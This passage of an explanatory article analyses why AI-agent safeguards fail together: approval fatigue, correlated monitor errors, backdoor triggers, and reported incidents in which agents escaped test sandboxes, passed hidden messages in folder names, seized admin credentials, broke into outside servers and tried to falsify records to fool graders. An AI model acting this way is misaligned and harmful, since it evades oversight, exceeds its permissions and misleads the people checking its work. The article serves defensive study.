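The obvious improvement is to ask less often. Suppose that only 2% of the requests are for irreversible actions, such as deleting data without a backup or sending it to an outsider, and that the company sends only those for review. The reviewer then has time to spend three minutes on each:

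| | Every request | Irreversible actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per day | 200 | 4 |
| Time per decision | 20 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Review time per day | 67 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Harmful share, if all harmful requests are irreversible | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 200 |
| Harmful share, if half of them are | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 400 |

The drawback of the new policy is that some harmful requests may never reach her. If $s$ is the share that do and $c$ is the share of those that she catches, she stops $s \times c$ of all harmful requests. With $s = 0.5$, she needs to catch more than 10% of the harmful requests she sees to do better than a tired reviewer who sees everything and catches 5%. Anthropic's testers caught 17% early in their sessions, when they had clicked through fewer prompts, and they weren't taking three minutes over each one.

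Alerts from a monitor can also narrow the work. If the monitor that Pallakonda and colleagues recommend flagged 1.73% of harmless calls and caught the harmful one, the reviewer would investigate about 174 alerts in those 50 days, only one of them for a real attack. But the reviewer wouldn't see an attack that the monitor failed to flag, whereas a rule that sends every outgoing email for review also covers emails that look harmless.

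Ordinary software should decide which actions are irreversible, because a backdoored agent could label its own request as routine. A company should treat running unknown code as irreversible, because the code may send out keys, and deleting the script afterwards won't get them back. A flaw planted in a commit is easy to remove once somebody notices it, so the best time for review is before the code goes into the live system.

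Some developers already work roughly this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes an engineer who uses auto mode for all his coding, often running three or four sessions at once, but switches back to manual approval when the work affects other teams. The Frontier Model Forum also recommends confirmation before high-stakes or irreversible actions.

### What makes an approval worth having

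Asking less often gives the reviewer a chance to think, but she also needs the right information. The prompt should show the complete command, including the destination, the files and the recipient, rather than a summary written by the agent. For the coding agent's download, the prompt should also show the script. The harness could fetch the script, display it and then run that same copy, because the attacker's server could supply a different one if the agent fetched it again after approval.

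Hiding the agent's explanation from reviewers may help too. Auto mode's classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but Anthropic removes the agent's commentary so that the agent can't talk the classifier into a bad decision. When Anthropic restored the commentary and tool results, the classifier did worse at catching actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. Nobody seems to have tried this with human reviewers of agents, but the experiment would be inexpensive.

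The request should also reach the reviewer through a channel that the agent can't write to or answer. If a reviewer could approve requests by replying to an email, an agent with access to that reviewer's email could approve its own. A prompt on a separate device works better, provided that the broker that will run the command writes the prompt from the actual call.

Finally, an action must not go ahead if nobody answers the request to approve it. Claude Code asks the user to step in if auto mode blocks three actions in a row or 20 in a session, but it ends the process instead when it runs with no user interface. The coding agent's company could hold a request for an irreversible action until somebody returns on 2 January and let the agent carry on with other work. Some jobs will then finish late. A company that can't tolerate delays has to use an enforced limit, which needs no approval, or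 accept the risk.

### The case that review is a formality

Resilient Cyber argues that keeping a human in the loop isn't working as designed, and asks what happens when companies stop pretending it is. Frontier Model Forum argues more mildly that checking every output becomes impractical when several agents work in parallel, and that a person who passively clicks through prompts may create only the illusion of oversight.

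For routine commands, a good classifier is probably safer than an average user approving each one, and Anthropic's data support this view. Among real sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. This evidence agrees with the experiment with testers but is weaker, because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

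That is a much stronger argument against asking people for approval 200 times a day than against asking them four times. Claude Code users reject only 3% of permission requests but 39% of the plans that Claude presents for approval, so they evidently read some of what they are asked to approve. They may reject a plan because they dislike its design rather than because it is unsafe, so the 39% doesn't measure how well they catch attacks. Approving a plan also can't stop a backdoor that activates later, when the trigger date appears in a log.

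People also know things that a classifier doesn't. In Anthropic's earlier tests, auto mode missed 17% of 52 real actions in which Claude went beyond its instructions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classed it as authorised by the user. The user knows whether "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) included permission to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

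Automating approvals also moves work to the people who review the finished code. Anthropic reports that business customers who adopted auto mode complete about 25% more pull requests. At Nuro, agents work overnight and return finished changes for people to review in the morning. If those reviewers have no extra time, they may rush code review just as people rushed approvals before.

### Examiners from outside

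An outside examiner can see how a developer trains and monitors its models, which a customer approving a command never sees. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing only the final version of a model is too late. Problems can occur while the developer uses an unreleased model internally, and much of the risk depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every deployment. A model may also recognise a test, which then acts as a trigger for good behaviour.

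In October 2026, Anthropic began giving staff from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish all its safety information because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious actors. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic can't veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it can require redactions.

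Those redactions can be extensive. In November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. METR could freely publish its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR had the right to say so, and to say whether its findings depended on the missing material.

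METR published an earlier review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), without redactions, even though Anthropic had the right to veto it. But the reviewers had worked only from the company's internal report. Reviewers who see more confidential information have more that they can't publish, so wider access doesn't necessarily give the public more evidence.

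On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The terms are narrower than Anthropic's. Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its six weeks of access aren't comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff, decides on requests for more access and can ask for redactions, and Transluce can't publish results on models that OpenAI uses only internally. The complete findings go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce accepts no payment for the work and will publish which access requests OpenAI refused.

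Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer pilot, with six people at OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their developers' controls and whether anyone could detect this from the models' reasoning. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. By 4 December, Apollo was saying publicly that its access was too narrow for a credible assessment. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) quotes Apollo's head of research as saying that OpenAI treated the job as covering "one part of one model's training".

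Some critics think the arrangement is too weak. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. METR discloses the social ties. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries instead that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control. If the public sees only an examiner's verdict, other researchers can't check the reasoning or improve the methods.

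These examiners won't be able to block a command when an agent issues it, but they might find the conditions that let a trigger go unnoticed, such as logs that a monitor never checks. METR's planned work at OpenAI, as Mowshowitz describes it, comes closest to this. METR will look for misbehaviour that OpenAI's own tests and monitors may have missed, searching the records of the company's largest reinforcement-learning run, in which a model learns from rewards. METR can choose what to look for, though only within the run that OpenAI has chosen.

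## Why several layers fail at once

Some faults, called common causes, open gaps in several layers at once, whereas a log that no monitor reads is a gap in only one. Common causes largely determine how much protection a company gets from having five layers. Six matter most for AI agents. The agent and its monitor may run on related models. Developers may tune every safeguard on the same tests. Several safeguards may read the same misleading text. One decision may switch off every safeguard. The same credentials may control the agent's actions, its logs and its backups. One supplier may provide both the agent and the software that protects it.

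### The same model behind agent and monitor

A company that needs a monitor quickly might use a second copy of the agent's model, but this is about the worst choice if that model has a weight backdoor. On 1 January, the monitor reads the date in the coding agent's terminal output. The date reaches the same edited neurons in the monitor, which may then start writing the download command instead of a verdict. The monitor has no shell, so it can't run the command, but if the harness treats a garbled verdict as approval, the agent's copy runs. The monitor might instead answer normally, since Zeng and colleagues found that their edit was less reliable in a format they hadn't fitted it to.

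An unrelated model wouldn't contain the edited neurons, but it could still make the same ordinary mistakes as the agent. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied this using models' answers to multiple-choice questions on two public leaderboards. For each pair of models, they took the questions that both got wrong and counted how often both chose the same wrong answer:

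| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer, expected by chance | Same wrong answer, measured |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 33% | 60% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 13% | 42% |

Models from the same company or with the same architecture agreed more often. More accurate models also made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different companies. One pair, from Google and the software company Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87% of the questions both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public link between them. A company that switches to a more capable monitor from another supplier may therefore gain accuracy but get less independence than it expected.

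For monitors, we need to know the joint miss rate, which is how often two monitors are wrong about the same case. These percentages don't measure that, because a multiple-choice question has several wrong answers, while a monitor that labels a command harmful or harmless can be wrong in only one way.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of similarity that adjusts for accuracy:

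$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often two models agree, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models with the same accuracies would agree. A value of 0 means the models agree no more often than independent models would, and 1 means they always agree. The full version also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

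Suppose two monitors each judge 90% of commands correctly. If their errors were independent, they would agree on 82% of commands: 81% that both get right and 1% that both get wrong. If they actually agree on 95%, $\kappa$ is $0.13/0.18$, or about 0.72, and both are wrong on 7.5% of commands rather than 1%.

Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 models' written answers to 8,707 difficult questions, without showing the judges the correct answers. Every judge tended to give higher marks to models that resembled it. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Llama had scored 51% on the multiple-choice version and Qwen2.5-7B 41%. After controlling for accuracy, the correlation between similarity and the judge's marks was still between 0.35 and 0.65.

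Several layers can fail at once partly because a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same one, as Kim and colleagues point out. Goel and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models favoured their own output. A monitor with these biases could overlook a flaw in code that resembles its own.

Using a panel of judges helps less than the number of judges suggests. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied ten judges whose errors had an average correlation of 0.21. The panel provided roughly as much information as 3.5 independent judges, which is also what the standard formula gives for $n$ judges with correlation $\rho$:

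$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1 + (n-1)\rho} = \frac{10}{1 + 9 \times 0.21} \approx 3.5.$$

As $n$ grows, the result approaches $1/\rho$, so at this correlation even a thousand judges would be worth fewer than five independent ones. Hossain and colleagues found that ignoring the shared errors made one system look significantly better than another, when the evidence didn't support it, in up to 28% of their comparisons.

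That formula applies to averaging the judges' opinions. If any one monitor can block an action, the joint miss rate, meaning how often all the monitors miss the same attack, matters more. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of attacks and their misses have a correlation of 0.21. Two monitors then both miss 2.9% of attacks, compared with 1% if they were independent. Ten independent monitors would all miss one attack in ten billion, but the beta-binomial, a common statistical model for correlated errors, gives about one in 2,000. Ten monitors are still far better than one, but multiplying their miss rates understates the joint miss rate by a factor of several million.

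A different type of judge may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with specialised decision models and found that the two types made correlated errors. The language models repeated nearly all of one decision model's confident errors, even with more reasoning. Some of these apparent errors may instead reflect disagreement among the human raters.

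None of these studies used commands from a backdoored agent, so the correlation for real attacks could be higher or lower. An attacker can raise the correlation by testing a payload on one popular model and keeping the version that gets through, because that version will probably also get past monitors that make similar mistakes. This affects guard models, automated monitors and AI auditors that inspect weights, but not a network rule, because no model has to interpret the rule.

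### Training methods with the same weaknesses

The methods that developers use to make models behave well can also fail for the same reasons. Dung and Mai compared seven of these methods against seven conditions that might make them fail:

- Developers won't pay for a method that is expensive or makes the model less capable.
- AI abilities become extreme or increase very suddenly.
- Models learn to deceive early in their training.
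- AI systems collude with each other.
- Narrow training produces emergent misalignment.
- Checking a piece of work is no easier than doing it.
- Good behaviour in training generalises badly to new situations.

| Method | How it works | Conditions that could defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| RLHF | People rate answers, and training rewards the better ones | 5 |
| RLAIF | An AI rates the answers, using written principles | 6 |
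| Weak-to-strong training | A weaker supervisor trains a stronger model | 6 |
| Debate | Two AIs argue opposite sides before a human judge | 5, and 1 unclear |
| Representation engineering | Developers adjust internal activity linked to concepts such as honesty | 2 |
| Iterated amplification | A person splits hard tasks among weaker AIs, whose combined skill trains a stronger one | 2 |
| Scientist AI | The system explains and predicts but doesn't pursue goals | 1, and 2 unclear |

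RLHF, RLAIF and weak-to-strong training are cheap and fit easily into the way companies already train models. The same five conditions could defeat all three, and collusion could also defeat RLAIF and weak-to-strong training. Combining them therefore provides much less protection than one would expect from three methods. Debate and representation engineering make a better pair, because only one condition on the list, bad generalisation, could defeat both.

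Bad generalisation is also the condition closest to conditional misbehaviour, since it includes models that behave well in training and differently elsewhere. According to the table, only Scientist AI avoids bad generalisation. Dung and Mai expect such a system to be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future.

The table records Dung and Mai's judgements, not measurements. They reasoned from published work and call their analysis exploratory. They also chose general conditions that could affect many methods, which makes overlap more likely. Their text and table don't always match. For example, they leave open in the table whether extreme or sudden progress would defeat Scientist AI, but write in the text that it could. Counting the conditions also doesn't show how likely each one is.

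All seven methods work on the model itself. Dung and Mai deliberately left out monitoring and similar controls, which they call promising because such controls differ so much from these methods. Their analysis therefore shows how safeguards can overlap within one layer but doesn't cover overlap between layers.

### The same tests for every safeguard

If a developer uses one collection of attacks to train a probe, set a monitor's threshold and refine the system prompt, all three defences will do well on those attacks. They may also all miss a type of attack that the collection leaves out, so their good scores aren't three independent pieces of evidence.

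Anthropic found a gap of this kind in 2026. It had never tested its models on a cybersecurity exercise that gave mixed signals about whether the targets were real and had no solution within the permitted scope. Its models faced a very similar situation when they broke into real organisations.

Anthropic then built several new tests, and the same models gave very different results on them. None of its released models reproduced a simplified version of an attack that OpenAI's agents had carried out in July. But in an exercise that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, Claude Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 did so in 31%. A developer who used only the first test might have concluded that all these models were safe. These percentages are probably higher than in ordinary use, because an automated auditor was trying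 to provoke bad behaviour.

Tests based on past incidents help prevent repeats, but if a developer also uses them to tune its safeguards, they no longer measure how well those safeguards will handle something new. For instance, OpenAI used what it learned from the July attack to make its monitors better at finding the same kinds of behaviour in old records. The monitors' success on those records is therefore weak evidence of how well they will detect the next attack.

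Enforced limits are less vulnerable because a network rule doesn't learn from examples, but somebody still has to test the right escape routes. OpenAI had tested and validated its sandbox, but its agents escaped through previously unknown flaws in connected software.

### The same misleading text

To judge an agent's actions, a monitor needs to read some of what the agent reads and writes. Text that misleads the agent can therefore mislead the monitor too, even if they are different models. For example, the reasoning monitors that Anthropic later tested on the Mythos 5 incident accepted the agent's claim that everything was simulated.

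The same can happen between agents. During the July incident, one of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's servers because they were outside its task. Another agent posted "GO" on a shared message board and set a six-minute deadline. The first agent treated the post as authorisation and continued. A monitor that read both the board and the agent's reasoning might have made the same mistake unless it had information on who was allowed to authorise the action.

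Poisoned context can also mislead human reviewers, especially if they see only the agent's summary. A reviewer who reads that a command "restores the test environment" may approve it for the same reason that the monitor did. Poisoned context can therefore defeat guard models, automated monitoring and human review at the same time. A check on the model's weights doesn't read the text, so it offers no protection against it, but a limit on network addresses applies regardless of the text.

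Sometimes the misleading text comes from the developer. In all four of Anthropic's incidents, Claude's prompt included the false claim that it had no internet access. Anthropic now asks outside testers to write boundaries as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", rather than as claims about the environment. This is sensible because an instruction still applies if somebody misconfigures the network.

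### One decision to switch safeguards off

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face. Nobody had planted a backdoor. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and an accompanying technical report explain why several safeguards were missing at once.

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit security flaws. The agents worked in sandboxes without direct internet access. They could install software through Artifactory, a package service that many of OpenAI's research workloads shared and that did have internet access. In May, agents in earlier training runs had discovered they could leave notes for one another in Artifactory. They later found a way to make it send web requests for them.

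OpenAI had several chances to stop this. In late May, one of its teams saw some of the messages and forbidden internet access, but the leaders who handled the later response didn't know how significant the messages were. On 27 June, a security tool detected an agent scanning the research network. The staff on call traced the scan to ExploitGym and said the test could continue. Scanning a network is normal in a hacking test, which may have made the alert seem less serious.

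The agents' traffic brought Artifactory down on 4 July. OpenAI rebuilt it with tighter controls and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. By the next day, the agents had found another way to reach the internet and were passing messages in folder names. Between 11 and 13 July, while looking for answers to the test, they ran commands on 41 Hugging Face servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private code repositories.

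The table combines OpenAI's account of each safeguard with its later estimate of what the missing ones would have done:

| Safeguard | During the test | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers for dangerous cybersecurity work | Off | Would have flagged the model's high-risk output |
| Production system prompt and harness | Not in use | Can make attacks on infrastructure over 100 times less likely |
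| Auto-review, in which a second model checks risky tool calls | Not in use | Would have flagged most dangerous actions in each run tested |
| Monitors that read the agents' reasoning | Not running on these tests | The current version would have alerted staff over a day before the break-in |
| Sandbox and network limits | On | Agents got around them through Artifactory |

OpenAI's estimates for the missing safeguards may be optimistic, because it made them after studying the attack. Four of the safeguards were missing because this was an internal test of the models' abilities. OpenAI deliberately left the classifiers off, since they would have hidden what the models could do, and it hadn't extended all its product safeguards to internal tests. A joint miss rate calculated from the four safeguards' normal performance would have been far too low, because each had a miss rate of 100% in this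 test.

The sandbox remained, but its network limits depended on Artifactory. The agents could not connect to the internet directly, but Artifactory could connect on their behalf. OpenAI therefore lost most of its judgement-based safeguards through one decision, and its main enforced limit failed because it relied on one shared service.

The incident also partly resembles conditional misbehaviour. The agents mostly misbehaved when they couldn't complete the task honestly, so an impossible task worked rather like an accidental trigger. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board came from that group. An unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that had been solved. A test with only solvable tasks might not have revealed the problem.

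Anthropic's incidents had a simpler cause. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) explains that a misunderstanding with Irregular, the company that built the exercises, had left the internet connection open, so Claude didn't have to break out of anything. Here too, Anthropic had turned off the usual cybersecurity safeguards to measure the models' abilities. It later acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* that it had depended mostly on one safeguard, the correct set-up of the test environment.

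The prompts also set no limits on which systems Claude could attack. In Anthropic's reruns of the Claude Opus 4.7 incident, a note that access was prohibited cut the share of runs in which the model acted against the real company from 69% to zero. In another incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally made its target unreachable and tried to abandon the task, but a fault in the harness kept it from stopping. It tried to give up seven more times before the session ended, and in the meantime it broke into another organisation's system.

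Some defences did work. OpenAI's network controls blocked an agent that tried to connect to the internet directly. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company detected the break-in itself and found no evidence that the agents had tampered with its public models or datasets. Agents took over a customer's application on Modal, a cloud computing company, but the barriers between Modal's customers held. In Anthropic's case, PyPI's security system automatically removed the malicious package. Some of OpenAI's agents read the message board and refused to take part.

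Most of these defences belonged to other organisations, so OpenAI and Anthropic couldn't have switched them off when they set up their tests. The defences also didn't depend on anyone knowing that the attacker was an AI agent in a test.

### The same credentials for actions, logs and backups

OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory login so that agents could install software. The login also let agents write files that other agents could read, so they built their first message board without exploiting any flaw. On 26 June, they exploited a flaw that gave the login administrator rights, which let them create new accounts and run commands on the service.

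Removing the shared login solved the problem only temporarily. On 19 July, according to OpenAI, agents running a different model found a key and some code that earlier agents had left in Artifactory's storage, and used them to become administrators again. They then gained control of a computing cluster and obtained tokens for services that manage OpenAI's secrets and cloud identities. They also created network components that could have exposed internal systems to the internet, so they could alter the boundary meant to contain them.

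Stolen or overly broad credentials can affect all five layers. With the right permissions, an agent could replace a model after its audit, turn off an input filter, change the list of approved tools and delete the log that a monitor reads. A human reviewer would then lose the evidence, and might also be unable to restore the system if the agent could change the backups.

OpenAI's agents sometimes tried to erase or falsify records to fool the software that graded their work. None of the attempts OpenAI observed changed the logs its graders and monitors read. This helped OpenAI reconstruct the attack, although its reasoning monitors hadn't been running at the time.

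### The same supplier or update channel

A company may keep its credentials separate but still get its agent, approval system and monitor from the same supplier. An attacker who gets into the supplier's update channel can then reach all three.

In July 2025, an attacker got a destructive instruction into an official release of Amazon's Q Developer extension, and some layers would have done little to stop it. Checking the release's origin would have shown that it came from Amazon, and inspecting the model's weights would have found nothing wrong. A filter on web pages and documents would have missed the instruction because it came with the extension. Few people read the contents of a routine update before installing it.

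A limit outside the extension, such as a cloud account without permission to delete, could still have contained the damage. So could a separate monitor that blocked large deletions. In this case, a syntax error stopped the instruction before it did any damage.

Security tools can be exposed through the same channel as other systems. When Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, one of the 15 systems that installed it was a security company's malware scanner. Anthropic believes the scanner treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. Claude's code ran on the scanner, stole its credentials and used them to get further into the company's systems.

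Suppliers' rules can also get in the way of recovery. Axios' *Hugging Face says AI agent behind internal breach* (2026) reports that Hugging Face first tried to analyse the attack with leading AI models, but their safeguards blocked work on malware. The company then ran GLM-5.2, a Chinese model with downloadable weights, on its own machines. If a company's response plan depends entirely on hosted models, several of them could block the same request during an incident.

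When many companies rely on the same model, one backdoor can also harm them all at once. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1% chance of a serious incident in a given year. The expected number of incidents is ten, whether or not the risks are independent. If they are independent, there will almost certainly be fewer than 30 incidents. If all the companies use the same model and the entire risk comes from one backdoor triggered by a date, there is a 99% chance of no incidents and a 1% chance of 1,000 on the same day. The people who investigate attacks and restore systems could probably handle ten incidents over a year, but not 1,000 in a day.

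Using different models only partly reduces this risk. Kim and colleagues simulated a job market in which each firm used a language model to rank the same applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If 20 firms chose independently at random, about 0.3% of applicants would get no interviews. When each firm instead used a randomly chosen language model, around 20% got none. Much of this agreement could be justified, because some applicants really were a poor match, but the firms' choices were still much closer to one shared decision than to 20 independent ones.

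Agents that send messages to each other can spread an implant even if it would die out within any single type of agent. Suppose each infected coding or email agent infects an average of 0.6 agents of its own type and 0.5 of the other type. Neither type could sustain the infection alone, but each infected agent causes an average of 1.1 new infections in total, so the number grows. In a less symmetrical example, Matsuoka calculated a growth factor of 1.092. Isolating the agents and controlling what they could save reduced it to 0.381, low enough for the infection to die out.

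### Which layers each cause affects

The table applies these common causes to the five layers. Its entries are judgements based on how the safeguards work and on the cases above, since nobody has measured most of these combinations.

| Common cause | Weights | Running model | Tool permissions | Automated monitoring | Human review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same model or training data | AI auditors may share blind spots | Guard models may share blind spots | Hold, unless the model writes the rules | May miss what the agent gets wrong | Weaker if people rely on the monitor |
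| Same tests | Scanners miss untested types of backdoor | Filters and probes miss untested attacks | Mostly hold, but untested routes may be open | Misses untested attacks | People trust scores that are too good |
| Same misleading text | No direct effect | Guard models may believe it | Hold, unless a model interprets the rules | May believe it | People may believe it, especially in a summary |
| One decision to switch safeguards off | Earlier checks still count | Filters and guards are off | Hold only if the decision leaves them on | Off | Nobody receives an alert |
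| Same credentials | Agent may replace a checked model | Agent may turn off filters | Agent may change its own limits | Agent may alter the logs | People may lose evidence and backups |
| Same supplier or update channel | A valid signature may cover a malicious file | An update may disable filters | Limits inside the product may fail | A monitor from the same supplier may fail | People rarely inspect routine updates |

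## Where to place defences so that they fail separately

Most causes that make safeguards fail together affect safeguards that have to recognise an attack, or systems the agent can change with its own credentials. To make a safeguard fail separately, a company can work out what the harm requires, then remove one of those requirements in a way the agent can't influence.

### The steps an attack can't do without

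Matsuoka does this for a deliberately extreme case, which he calls "Order 66" after the command in *Star Wars* that turns an army against its own commanders. Many agents carry the same hidden rule, and a common signal makes them delete every file, repository and backup they can reach. He found no public record of such an attack, but his list of what it requires is useful for smaller attacks too. It has six core steps:

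| Step | What it means | What can block it | Kind of safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implant ($I$) | A harmful conditional rule is in the weights, memory or harness | Inspecting the weights, checking where files came from | Mostly judgement |
| Dormancy ($D$) | The rule survives until the attacker needs it | Finding it in tests, rebuilding memory | Mostly judgement |
| Trigger ($T$) | The agent meets the condition | Filtering the input | Judgement |
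| Authority ($A$) | The harness lets the agent carry out the action | Tool broker, sandbox | Enforced limit |
| Writable target ($W$) | The action can reach something valuable | Read-only storage, separate accounts | Enforced limit |
| Failed recovery ($U$) | The company can't contain or repair the damage | Protected backups, revocable credentials | Enforced limit, once somebody notices the damage |

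An attack on this scale also has to reach many agents, and Matsuoka describes three routes. A popular model or plugin can carry the implant to everyone who installs it, and a mass email can then supply the trigger. Clean agents can pick up the rule after release, for example from a shared memory, and wait for a similar email. Or infected agents can pass it to other agents directly, as a worm does. In symbols, where $\vee$ means "or",

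$$\text{mass deletion} = (I \wedge D \wedge T \wedge A \wedge W \wedge U) \wedge \big[(R_I \wedge R_T) \vee (R_S \wedge R_T) \vee R_P\big].$$

$R_I$ means that a common release spreads the implant widely enough, and $R_S$ means that shared memory or configuration does so. $R_P$ means that agents infect one another, and $R_T$ means that the trigger reaches enough agents.

A cut set is a set of steps such that blocking all of them stops every version of the attack. Matsuoka proves that each of the six core steps is a cut set by itself, because every version needs all six. To stop the attack by blocking its spread, a company has to block either both $R_T$ and $R_P$ or all three of $R_I$, $R_S$ and $R_P$. Vetting every model and plugin blocks only $R_I$, so the attack can still spread through shared memory and worms.

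This result in logic assumes that a blocked step is blocked every time, but real limits sometimes fail. In a test of a working sandbox on forbidden commands, *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) counts one genuine escape among the 66 commands that the sandbox could evaluate. It also reports that a sandbox that stops an agent from writing to a file may still let the agent delete it. A careful company will therefore block at least two steps, even though blocking one is enough in theory.

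For theft, the five conditions for a data leak replace this list. Recovery also helps much less, because a company can replace a stolen key but can't make customers' medical records secret again.

### Four ways to set up an agent

Matsuoka applies the same reasoning to four architectures:

| Architecture | Controls outside the model | Routes still open | Worst remaining outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
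| Chat-only model on a local machine | No tools, credentials, network access or saved memory | None, because the model has no authority to act | Misleading text, or a user who passes on a secret |
| Isolated agent with tools | Sandboxed workspace, fixed start-up files, no messages or egress, a snapshot to restore | The agent can do local damage but can't spread it | Loss of the workspace until somebody restores it |
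| Networked agents with shared memory | Almost none: broad tools, editable plugins, common credentials, no separate recovery | All three | Simultaneous deletion and repeated reinfection |
| Hardened networked agents | Signed releases, controlled memory writes, filtered messages, least privilege, unchangeable backups, external logs | None, with at least two enforced cuts in each | One agent misbehaves without wider damage |

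These entries are deductions, and Matsuoka did not build or attack the four systems. The first row has some experimental support. When Haryati and Zychlinski gave their backdoored model no tools, it never attempted its attack.

The coding agent's original setup is closest to the third row because it includes a shell, email and cloud keys, even though the agent works alone. Moving the agent to the second row would stop the 1 January download, but it could no longer email anyone or fetch new packages. The fourth row keeps those abilities but takes much more work to build. Its two cuts also protect less if they depend on the same login or service, as OpenAI's network limits depended on Artifactory.

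### A weak limit can add more than a good detector

The earlier example with easy and hard cases shows why the type of safeguard matters. Each detector misses 1% of easy cases and 90% of hard ones, and 10% of cases are hard. Two such detectors jointly miss 8.1%. A third detector that finds the same cases hard gives

$$0.9 \times 0.01^3 + 0.1 \times 0.9^3 \approx 7.3\%.$$

If an enforced limit replaces the third detector and misses 30% of cases, no matter how hard they are to recognise, the joint miss rate becomes $0.3 \times 8.1\% \approx 2.4\%$. On its own, the limit misses about three times as many cases as a detector, which misses 9.9%. But the limit would have to miss about 90% of cases before the third detector was as useful an addition.

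The 30% isn't random, though. It consists of harmful actions that the limit permits, such as sending a key by email when the limit covers only web traffic. An attacker who knows this can choose one of those actions, just as he can choose a hard case:

| Safeguards | Mixed attacks | Hard cases only | Hard cases that use permitted actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two detectors | 8.1% | 81% | 81% |
| Three detectors | 7.3% | 73% | 73% |
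| Two detectors and the limit | 2.4% | 24% | 81% |

The limit contributes nothing against the best-informed attacker, except that it forces him to use permitted actions. The company should therefore keep those actions few and easy to inspect or undo.

### What happens with real safeguards

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, measured whether two kinds of check on an agent's actions fail together: a set of 174 rules that look for patterns in the text of a proposed action, and language models acting as judges. Yang ran them all on 1,119 actions, 560 of them labelled as actions a safeguard should block.

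Two of the judges, Claude Haiku and Claude Opus, each missed 10.5% of those 560 actions. If they had failed independently, 1.1% would have got past both, but 5.2% did. The rules missed 13.4%, more than either judge, but only 1.3% got past both the rules and Opus. Opus missed about half of the actions that Haiku missed, but only 9% of those that the rules missed.

Yang converts such results into an equivalent number of independent layers,

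$$n = \frac{\ln P_{\text{joint}}}{\ln g},$$

where $P_{\text{joint}}$ is the joint miss rate and $g$ is the geometric mean of the individual miss rates. For Haiku and Opus, $n$ is $\ln 0.052 / \ln 0.105$, or about 1.3. When Yang counted a referral to a human as a miss, pairs of judges were worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers and the rules plus one judge were worth 1.9 to 2.1. Taking the second judge from another company made little difference.

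A safeguard's accuracy when used alone poorly predicted how much it added to the others. Extra rules for cloud services cut the rule set's miss rate by a fifth but caught nothing that a panel of three judges missed. A crude list of 50 forbidden patterns, which missed 86% of harmful actions when used alone, caught two or three of the cases that each panel missed. A company choosing its next safeguard should therefore test it on the attacks that got past the existing ones.

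Unlike the enforced limit in the calculation above, these rules have to recognise danger from wording. On a set of cloud and infrastructure commands they weren't written for, they missed 53%. They seem to fail separately from the judges because they process the text so differently. Yang says the data showed no link between the two kinds of failure but did not establish independence. No attacker was adapting to the safeguards, and none of the actions came from a backdoored model.

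### What belongs in which layer

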